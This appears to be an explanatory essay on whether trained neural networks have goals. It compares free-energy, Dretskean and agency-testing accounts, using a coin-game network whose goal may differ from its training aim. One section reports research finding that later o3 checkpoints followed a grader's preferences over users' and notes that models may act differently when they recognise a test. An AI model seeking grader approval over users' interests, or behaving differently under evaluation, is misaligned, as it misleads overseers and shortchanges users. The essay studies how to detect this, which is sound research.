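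*A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle* (2022) replies to Bruineberg and colleagues by proposing a continuum between treating blankets as tools and treating them as real boundaries. On this view, some ways of dividing up the network can be more realistic than others, but a supporter still has to explain what makes them more realistic.

### What does "as if" mean?

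Suppose the network does fit the mathematics. Friston's papers often say that a system behaves "as if" it were making inferences. Friston explains in *The Physics of 'As If'* that the phrase means the same equations describe both the system's dynamics and a process of inference.

Friston is responding to Michael Kirchhoff's book *The Idealized Mind* (2025). According to Friston, Kirchhoff argues that the brain has generative models and performs probabilistic inference only under an idealised description. The worry is that what holds under this description may not hold for real brains.

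Friston would answer "yes and no" if asked whether his theory contains any spherical cows, meaning unrealistic simplifications. Someone landing on the moon needs to know where the craters are, but an astronomer can describe the moon's motion by treating it as a sphere with only a position and a velocity. Friston calls this description exact at the astronomer's scale, and says that inference is likewise an exact description of the brain at the scale of large groups of neurons. Kirchhoff could reply that the astronomer's description is only very close, because the moon's uneven shape slightly affects its orbit.

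But an exact description would not settle which goal the coin network has, because its behaviour in training fits the goal of getting the coin and the goal of reaching the right-hand end equally well. The boat whose harbour always lay to the north presents the same problem. Friston himself says that the equivalence "lends itself to multiple interpretations".

The free energy principle can identify a system's preferred states as the ones it typically occupies. Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston (2022), in *On the Map-Territory Fallacy Fallacy*, acknowledge that this formalises the truism that, on average, "systems will do what it is that they do on average". This definition gives the wrong answer for the coin network. Suppose that a level lasts 100 frames and the character touches the coin only in the last one. Touching the coin has a probability of 0.01 and a surprise of 4.61, while not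 touching it has a probability of 0.99 and a surprise of 0.01. The network would therefore count as preferring not to touch the coin.

A supporter could turn to the version of the principle that assigns surprise to whole paths, but this does not by itself distinguish the network's goals from its habitual mistakes. A run that missed the coin would be surprising because the typical path ends there. If the character always gets stuck behind the same crate for ten frames, a run without this delay would be surprising too, yet we would not conclude that the network wants to get stuck.

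Critics say that supporters of the free energy principle confuse the map with the territory, treating inference as something the system does when it is only part of the scientist's description. *Living models or life modelled?* (van Es, 2020) argues for treating the models purely as scientific instruments. Ramstead and colleagues deny the confusion, describing the principle as a map of the part of the territory that itself behaves like a map. A scientist can use this map without assuming that the system literally performs inference, just as an astronomer can calculate a planet's orbit without assuming that the planet calculates it.

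They also defend a very broad definition of inference. On their view, if one thing's states track the statistics of another, it is estimating them, and estimation is inference by definition. They accept that this works in both directions, so a system's environment also models the system. In the game, the character's position tracks the network's choices, so the game would count as having beliefs about the network. Physicists may find this convention useful, but if modelling in this sense gave the network goals, it would also give the game goals.

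Ramstead and colleagues add that, for any specific system, the choice of generative model does "most of the heavy lifting". For the coin network, a scientist would have to choose between a model that prefers the coin and one that prefers the right-hand end, because the principle does not determine which to use.

### Thermostats, tea and planning

If anything that acts as if it had preferred states has goals, then a thermostat has goals. Perhaps a rock does too, since its temperature tracks that of the air.

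In *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle* (2023), Byrnes accepts that the brain predicts its inputs but calls the free energy principle an unfalsifiable tautology. He grants that a tautology can be useful. Physicists, for example, keep needing Noether's theorem, a tautology that derives conserved quantities from symmetries in the laws of physics. But Byrnes says he has yet to see a claim about the brain's algorithms that was easier to discuss with the principle than without it.

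Byrnes illustrates this with questions about thermostats. One is what happens when two thermostats share a heater that comes on only when both call for heat. Someone who thinks of them as feedback devices can see that the room will settle near the lower of the two settings, but this is much harder to see if one thinks of each thermostat as predicting a constant temperature. He also objects to using the word "prediction" both for this and for what a weather-forecasting computer does, which is to produce a signal now that matches a different signal later.

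Byrnes suggests testing any claim about what the principle implies by looking for a very simple system that maintains itself but lacks the claimed feature. If thermostats lack goals, the principle does not imply goals. Someone can insist that thermostats do have goals, but then saying that the coin network has goals means only that it contains a feedback loop.

Defenders have replied that a general framework is meant to cover bacteria as well as brains, and that engineers' intuitions about feedback may fail for systems that nobody designed part by part, such as brains and trained networks. Which description best predicts a system's behaviour is then an empirical question. This is a reasonable defence of the framework, but it doesn't support the argument about goals, because preferences about the future are part of active inference, not the free energy principle itself.

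Beni and Friston similarly reserve agentic purposes for systems whose models include their own actions as causes of what they will observe. They allow that even a cup of tea has a goal in a weak sense, because it approaches room temperature, but its next temperature depends only on its present temperature and the room's. A person with hot tea can consider adding cold milk, or taking a careful sip to find out how hot it is, and choose between these actions by the results she expects. The weather and evolution have no models that include their own actions, so they have no purposes in this sense, although a scientist can describe both as minimising free energy.

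On this criterion, training has no agentic purpose because, like evolution, it favours what has worked without predicting the results of alternatives. The trained network might still have one. It plans if it compares what would happen after a jump with what would happen after a pause, but not if it has only learned to run right and jump at gaps. The Sokoban network is a better candidate, because Bush and colleagues found plans in its activity.

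However, Beni and Friston sometimes say only that such systems "appear to" plan. A network that had memorised the best route through every level would appear to plan until someone gave it a new level. If appearing to plan is enough, the criterion is as permissive as the "as if" description; otherwise, researchers have to look inside the network. Even if they found that it plans, they would still not know its goal, which could be the coin or the right-hand end of the level.

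### How feedback can create reasons

In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), the philosopher Fred Dretske gave a stronger argument for a link between feedback and goals, starting from learning instead of persistence.

In many thermostats, a metal strip bends as the temperature changes and switches on the heating. An engineer connected the strip to the switch because the bend indicates the temperature, so the purpose is the engineer's. In an animal that learns, feedback can make the connection. Suppose a rat gets food by pressing a lever, but only while a light is on, and some state of its brain occurs only when it sees the light. The food strengthens the link between this state and pressing the lever. Because the state indicates that the light is on, it comes to make the rat press, and for Dretske this makes the state a reason for which the rat acts.

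Dretske separates what triggers a movement from what explains why the trigger has that effect. When a trained rat presses a lever in response to a light, the light triggers the press, and the history of rewarded presses explains why the light makes the rat press the lever rather than run away. On this account, a cooling cup of tea doesn't have a goal, because it doesn't cool because cooling succeeded in the past.

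Reinforcement learning can recruit a state in the coin network in much the same way. Suppose one unit becomes active when a coin is on the screen. Running right when the unit was active led to rewards, so training strengthened the connection from this unit to running right. The unit now affects behaviour because of what it indicates.

In training, the unit was active only near the right-hand end of the level, so it indicated the end of the level as reliably as it indicated the coin. The history of feedback is the same on either interpretation, so we can't use it to decide between them.

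Now suppose the coin is to the character's left. The unit becomes active and the character runs right, away from the coin. Training has recruited a state that responds to coins, but it does not steer the character towards them. At most, the state works like a belief about the situation. To have the coin as its goal, the network would need something else.

Dretske's account of desire suggests what that might be. Roughly, an animal desires an outcome if it is in a state that makes the outcome reinforcing. A hungry rat, unlike one that has just eaten, becomes more likely to repeat whatever brought it food. During training, touching the coin was reinforcing for the network. But the training program turned rewards into changes in behaviour, whereas a rat's own brain does this.

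If we count the program as part of the system, the combined system could have desired the coin during training. Once engineers freeze the weights and use the network alone, nothing reinforces its behaviour, so on this reading of Dretske the desire disappears. The belief-like reasons can remain, because the history that explains them hasn't changed.

It seems that a desire can persist after learning stops. If an injury prevented someone from learning anything new, they could still want a drink and look for one. Their thirst would still direct what they did, even if success no longer changed their habits. A frozen network could also have a goal, but only if something in its activity or weights directs its behaviour similarly. Freezing also leaves one kind of feedback in place, since the network still receives the result of each move before it selects the next.

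### Does the kind of training matter?

The philosopher Patrick Butlin applied Dretske's account to machine learning in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (2022) and found that it does not separate agents from other trained systems. A network that learns from labelled photographs also comes to produce its outputs because of what its inputs indicate, but it only sorts pictures. Butlin argues that systems trained by reinforcement learning are agents and those trained by supervised learning are not, because only reinforcement learning takes account of how an output affects later inputs.

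For instance, the character may need to step back to the left, away from the coin, before it can jump a wide gap. Reinforcement learning can still strengthen this move, because the reward arrives at the end of the run and the program gives some of the credit to earlier moves. A supervised program would strengthen the move only if somebody had labelled it as correct. Byrnes similarly argues against treating perception and action as one process, because the correct answer is available after a failed prediction, but an agent whose action fails isn't shown what it should have done instead.

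Butlin's criterion distinguishes a language model that has only learned to predict existing text from one that developers have also trained on multi-step tasks. In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, he proposes that systems that use a model of their environment to search ahead have a higher grade of agency and may act for reasons. This is close to Beni and Friston's emphasis on planning.

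However, a criterion based on training can classify two identical networks differently. Engineers could use supervised learning to make a second network copy the coin network's moves, and it could end up with exactly the same weights. Judged by its own training, the copy would not be an agent, although it would respond to every screen exactly as the original does. A defender of the criterion could say that the copy inherits its agency from the original, or that agency does depend on history. But knowing which network is which would not help anyone predict their behaviour.

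### The goal of training and the goal of the network

Whether or not the coin network is an agent, its goal may differ from the aim of its training. People who speak of "the goal" may have the engineers, the training program or the network in mind:

| | During training | After freezing, with the coin moved |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers | Want a network that gets coins | Still want one, but may not have one |
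| Training program | Strengthens moves that led to the coin | No longer runs |
| Network | Runs right and gets the coin | May go to the coin, the right-hand end or neither |

Training with a different aim could have produced the same network, so we can't infer that the network has the same goal as its engineers.

Suppose two teams start with identical networks and train them on the same levels, with the same sequence of random choices. One team rewards touching the coin, while the other rewards reaching the right-hand end of the level. Since the coin is always at the end, both rewards arrive at the same moments. Training therefore makes the same changes to the weights and produces identical networks.

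The two teams wanted different things, but their networks are identical and will behave the same way when someone moves the coin. If the character runs past the coin to the right-hand end, the team that rewarded the coin will find that its network has not learned what the team meant to teach, while the other team may think its training worked.

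## What tests could show that a trained network has goals?

The two teams can't tell from the training history whether their networks pursue the coin or the right-hand end of the level. They have to test this by observing the networks' behavior, changing their circumstances or examining their internal workings.

### Is a goal the better description?

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares two descriptions of the same behaviour. A device description gives a response for each kind of situation. An agent description names a goal and assumes that the system usually makes the best move towards it. The paper starts with even odds between the two and uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each from the behaviour alone.

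Suppose a boat can move north, south, east or west, and an observer records ten moves. Under the agent description, the boat is heading for one of four equally likely harbours and makes the best move 90% of the time. Under the device description, the boat has one rule for each kind of surroundings. Each rule is equally likely to specify any of the four directions, and the boat follows it 90% of the time.

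Suppose the boat makes ten moves between rocks, meets new surroundings at each one and always takes the only shortest route to one harbour. Under the agent description, these moves have a probability of about 0.25 × 0.9¹⁰ = 0.087. Under the device description, ten separate rules must all point the right way, which has a probability of 0.25¹⁰, or about one in a million. The odds favour an agent by about 91,000 to 1. But if the boat goes north ten times across open water, the device description needs only one rule and also gives a probability of 0.087, so the two descriptions tie.

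Orseau and colleagues tried the method on a triangle that moved around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. When the triangle went straight to a balloon, the odds favoured an agent by about 940 to 1. They still favoured an agent when the triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away. When it ran in circles or turned whenever it met a wall, the odds favoured the device description, although an observer might have said that it wanted to avoid walls.

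In another run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. The agent description did much better than the device description if it allowed for a change of goal, but worse if it didn't. The result therefore depends on which goals the observer thinks of.

The method also doesn't show how a system works. Orseau and colleagues point out that one of the networks in AlphaGo plays Go well without searching ahead. The network only reacts to the board, but the agent description, "it wants to win", is still better because it is much shorter than a list of the network's weights.

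### How goal-directed is the behaviour?

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace the choice between agent and device with a score. They ask how much better one can predict a system's actions by assuming that it pursues a certain goal than by guessing at random:

score = average of [ ln p(action) − ln(1/n) ]

Here n is the number of available actions, and p is the prediction for an agent that pursues the goal with a given reliability but is otherwise as random as possible. The researcher chooses the reliability that best predicts the actions.

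In their example, a mouse starts between two squares, one of which holds cheese, and can see which one it is.

| How often the mouse goes towards the cheese | Score |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 80% | 0.19 |
| 100% | 0.69 |
| 0% | 0.69 |

For the second row, the average log probability is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50, compared with −0.69 for guessing. The last row has the maximum score because a mouse that always avoids the cheese is just as unlikely to do so by accident as one that always reaches it. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could give such a mouse a negative score instead.

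If the researcher doesn't know the goal, a program can search a family of possible goals for the one with the highest score. In a small grid world, MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the area that counted as the goal. The score for the official goal fell, because success became easier and so was weaker evidence that the agent was aiming for that goal. The score from the search stayed higher, because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal fitted its behaviour better.

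On its training levels, the coin network would get the same score for "reach the coin" as for "reach the right-hand end". The teams could separate the two goals by putting the coin on the left in half the levels. If the character still always ran right, the score would be 0 for the coin and 0.69 for the right-hand end, counting only the choice between left and right. This works only because someone thought of both goals and of a test that separates them.

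MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system scores zero for any outcome it can't influence. A system that always responds to the same situation in the same way gets the maximum score for the goal of taking exactly the actions it takes. They therefore say that scoring a language model on the text it outputs would not be very insightful. A researcher has to choose an outcome beyond the text, such as whether a user changes their mind.

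### Would it adapt if its actions had different effects?

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) define agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world differently. A rock of the right size to block a pipe is very good at stopping water, but it would not change if the pipe were wider. *Discovering Agents* uses this example against methods like that of Orseau and colleagues, which consider only what a system actually does.

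They imagine a mouse on ice. It moves in the direction it chooses 75% of the time and slips the other way otherwise. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 0.9 and on the left otherwise. The mouse gets the cheese with a probability of 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70 if it chooses right, and 0.30 if it chooses left. If an experimenter makes the ice so slippery that the mouse goes the wrong way 75% of the time, these two probabilities swap. A mouse that wants the cheese and has had a chance to learn about the ice will then choose left.

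A second experiment shows whether the mouse cares about the cheese or about being in the right-hand square. The experimenter makes the cheese arrive at random, wherever the mouse is. If the mouse then stops adapting to changes in the ice, its position mattered only as a way to get the cheese. The teams studying the coin network could apply the same test if they let the network learn about each change.

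Kenton and colleagues apply that condition to a heater that someone has altered so that it cools the room. The thermostat still switches the heater on when the room is cold, so the thermostat alone isn't an agent. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat and its design process together are an agent. Similarly, reinforcement learning and the network it trains together count as an agent, but the frozen network alone generally doesn't, because it won't adapt if its actions have new effects.

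The word "generally" matters for language models. If someone swaps the effects of two commands, a model with fixed weights can read the unexpected result and switch to the other command. This changes its behaviour in the rest of the task but not its rule for turning text into words. Kenton and colleagues accept that what counts as a decision depends on which variables a researcher includes, so a researcher could reasonably classify this model either way.

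The proof that the method finds the right agents and goals also assumes that agents always respond optimally to a change. An agent could fail to adapt and still have a goal.

### Would it side with its users or its grader?

Experimenters can also change what a model believes about the world without changing the world itself. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) describes how to use this method to test whether language models try to please the graders that score them.

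Suppose researchers teach a model that its grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way to write a loop in Python. If the model starts writing them, it may be trying to satisfy the grader, or it may have inferred that users want them. To distinguish these goals, the researchers have to teach the model that the grader and users favor different things, for instance that the grader rewards list comprehensions and users want ordinary loops. The two possible goals then lead to different programs.

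The researchers instilled such beliefs by training the models further on synthetic documents. The test question doesn't need to mention the grader, which helps in testing models that behave differently when they recognise a test.

In July 2026, Højmark and colleagues reported such a test in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. They taught versions of OpenAI's model o3 that the grader rewarded one thing and that users or developers wanted another. The versions came from different stages of one reinforcement learning run without safety training, and the later ones followed the grader more.

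This is stronger evidence than good performance on the original tasks, where pleasing the grader and helping the user usually require the same answer. Similarly, the agents that preferred red and blue made different choices despite identical beliefs, which showed that their preferences differed. But comparing versions of the model assumes that they all learned the two beliefs equally well. Teaching a model new beliefs by further training also changes its weights, so the tested model differs slightly from the one the original training run produced. And the result concerns behaviour, so it doesn't show whether or where the model represents the grader's approval as an end state.

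### Reading beliefs and goals from internal states

Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, state exactly when one can read a machine's internal states as beliefs and its outputs as the pursuit of a goal. The researcher supplies a POMDP with a reward, and a map that assigns a belief to each internal state. The reading is consistent if it meets two conditions:

1. After every input that the POMDP allows, the machine's new internal state maps to the belief that Bayes' rule gives.
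2. The machine's output is always the best action for its current belief, given the reward.

One of Biehl and Virgo's machines stores a single number between 0 and 1. It takes one action when the number is below 0.1188 and another when it is higher. They read the number as the probability that the world is in the first of two hidden states. If the number is 0.5, one of the machine's two possible inputs changes it to 0.648, which is exactly the posterior in their POMDP.

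The beliefs have to be consistent but not necessarily true. The machine would still satisfy both conditions in a world that worked quite differently from the POMDP, although its actions might then achieve nothing.

The conditions are too strict because they require exact Bayesian updating, which a trained network will probably only approximate. They are also too easy to meet. For any machine without randomness, a researcher can invent a hidden world that copies the machine's internal states and a reward for doing whatever the machine does. Both conditions then hold automatically. The test is informative only if the hidden states describe the machine's actual surroundings and the goal is something other than the machine's own actions.

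To find out how a trained network's activity corresponds to its beliefs, researchers often train a second, smaller network, called a probe, to recover some fact about the world from that activity. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, February 2026) combined this method with behavioural tests.

They studied GPT-OSS-20B, OpenAI's open-weight language model. The model saw a text map of a grid with walls, its own position and a goal, and had to reach the goal in as few steps as possible. The grids ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares, and on average 97.3% of the model's moves were optimal on the smallest and 78.7% on the largest. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so the model wasn't just favouring one direction, as the boat that always went north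 did.

Arghal and colleagues then added a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When there was no door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves went towards the key. In a maze with two equally short routes, it took the one with a useless key about two-thirds of the time. The instruction to reach the goal therefore doesn't fully describe what guided its moves. The researchers suggest it may have learned to associate keys with progress in games.

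A network can also fail because it lacks ability. In a pilot test with part of the grid hidden, both GPT-OSS-20B and the more capable GPT-5.1-Thinking retraced their steps unnecessarily and walked towards known dead ends. An observer who judged only by success might wrongly conclude that the models weren't trying to reach the goal.

The researchers trained probes on the model's activity just before it began to reason, to test how it represented its situation. The better type of probe correctly identified the contents of about 70% of squares. Its estimates of where the model and the goal were located were off by less than two squares on average, but it often missed walls.

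On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were optimal on the researchers' decoded map. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 57.9% were right on the decoded map. The researchers take this to mean that many mistakes come from an imprecise representation of the grid rather than from a lack of goal-directedness. Some matches would occur by chance, since a random move is right a quarter of the time when only one of four moves is best. The real grid also predicted the model's moves better than the decoded map did, at about 87%.

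Other probes tried to recover the model's next ten moves.

| Moves recovered exactly | Before reasoning | After reasoning | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| First move | 41.5% | 66.5% | 25% |
| First five moves | 7.3% | Lower than before reasoning | 0.1% |

The activity therefore contains some information about later moves, and reasoning seems to shift it towards the next move. But real routes often repeat a move, so random guessing is easy to beat.

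A probe can show that a network contains information without showing that the network uses it. A thermometer on a kitchen wall carries information about whether the oven is on, but changing its reading won't affect the oven. Arghal and colleagues therefore replaced some of the model's activity with activity from a run with the model or the goal somewhere else, and checked whether its move changed accordingly. When they did this at a single layer, the move never changed in 456 attempts. It always changed when they replaced the activity at all layers, but that comes close to giving the model a different grid. It therefore remains unclear whether the maps and plans they decoded guide the model. Bush and colleagues had more success with the Sokoban network, which carried out a different plan when they altered its activity.

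### Grading agency by control

In an April 2026 paper, independent researcher Philip Wilson and colleagues, including Friston, propose using active inference models to grade agency. They say that an agent's actions should be intentional (based on beliefs and desires), rational (following from its model of the world) and explainable (causally traceable to its internal states). An active inference agent meets these criteria by design, because anyone can inspect its beliefs, preferences and the scores that led to its choice.

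Their measure of agency is empowerment, an older concept that indicates how much control an agent has over what it will observe next:

empowerment = highest possible value of I(action; next observation)

I is the mutual information, or how much the action reveals about the observation, and the maximum is over all the ways an agent could choose its actions. If each action fully determines its result, empowerment is log₂ of the number of different results.

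They calculated it in a maze like the rat's, with cheese as the food. Once the agent goes left or right, it is trapped and sees the same thing forever.

| Situation | Results the agent can tell apart in advance | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 2 (the cue, or an even chance of cheese or shock) | 1 bit |
| In the trap | 1 | 0 bits |
| After seeing the cue | 3 (the cue, cheese or shock) | 1.585 bits |

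Going left and going right count as one option at the start because the agent expects the same outcome from both. They count as two once the agent has seen the cue, so gaining information increases its control.

Friston and colleagues call these three levels of agency intermediate, zero and high. They argue that physical constraints are the only way to govern agents with zero agency, that intermediate agents also respond to direct controls and to changes in their preferences, and that highly agentic systems require "internalist governance" through norms or preferences.

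The simulation doesn't test this conclusion, because nobody tried to control the agent by any of these means. A single agent also receives all three grades within two moves, so the grade describes the agent's situation as much as the agent itself. A locked door would still stop the agent that has seen the cue.

Empowerment is also weak evidence of goals. The calculation assumes that the agent can choose any action, so an agent that had the same beliefs but moved at random would get the same score. If the calculation took preferences into account, an agent that strongly prefers cheese would always score 0, because it would always make the same choice. The score also depends on how researchers define observations. In a standard version of the maze with 24 possible observations, empowerment is already at its maximum at the start.

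Above all, the researchers set their agent's beliefs and preferences by hand. They suggest that the method could grade other AI systems, but applying it to a trained network would first require finding the network's beliefs and preferences, and the simulation provides no way to do that.

### A thermostat, a language model and an agent with tools

The table compares the likely test results for a thermostat, a language model with fixed weights answering a single question, and the same model working on a long task with tools.

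| Test | Thermostat | Model answering one question | Model working with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent or device description | Close to a tie | Depends on the goals the observer considers | Agent, if one goal explains many varied steps |
| Score for goal-directedness | Maximum, for the set temperature | Uninformative for its own text | Useful for results such as a working program |
| Adapting to new effects | Fails | Gets no chance to notice them | Can pass within a task |
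| Exact beliefs and best actions | Passes, if its sensor is exact | Probably fails | Probably fails |
| Finding and altering a goal state | Easy: turn the dial | Possible in principle | Possible in principle |
| Contrasting beliefs | Doesn't apply | Applies | Applies |
| Empowerment | 1 bit | About 17 bits, if its own words count | Depends on the results it can produce |

The thermostat does well on several tests because it has a simple target and nearly always takes the right action. Orseau and colleagues call it a borderline case, since "heat when the room is cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. The thermostat fails when the heater starts to cool the room. Under Friston's definition, it is merely reactive.

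The 17-bit figure arises because a language model takes each token it has written as input before it writes the next. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, its choice of token can change its next input by log₂ 100,000 = 16.6 bits. This is ten times the highest grade in the maze, but a network with random weights would get the same figure. A better measure would count only results outside the text, which a model that answers one question usually doesn't receive as input.

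The model with tools is easier to test. Suppose it has to repair a program, and an experimenter swaps the effects of two commands. If the model notices, changes its method and still repairs the program, a fixed list of responses would poorly explain its behaviour. However, it was instructed to repair the program, so this shows that it can pursue a goal it has been given, not that it has one of its own. To look for a goal of its own, researchers could lead the model to believe that the user wants one result and the grader rewards another, then see which result it produces. They could then search its activity for a state that represents that result, and alter the state to see whether the model starts working towards a different one.
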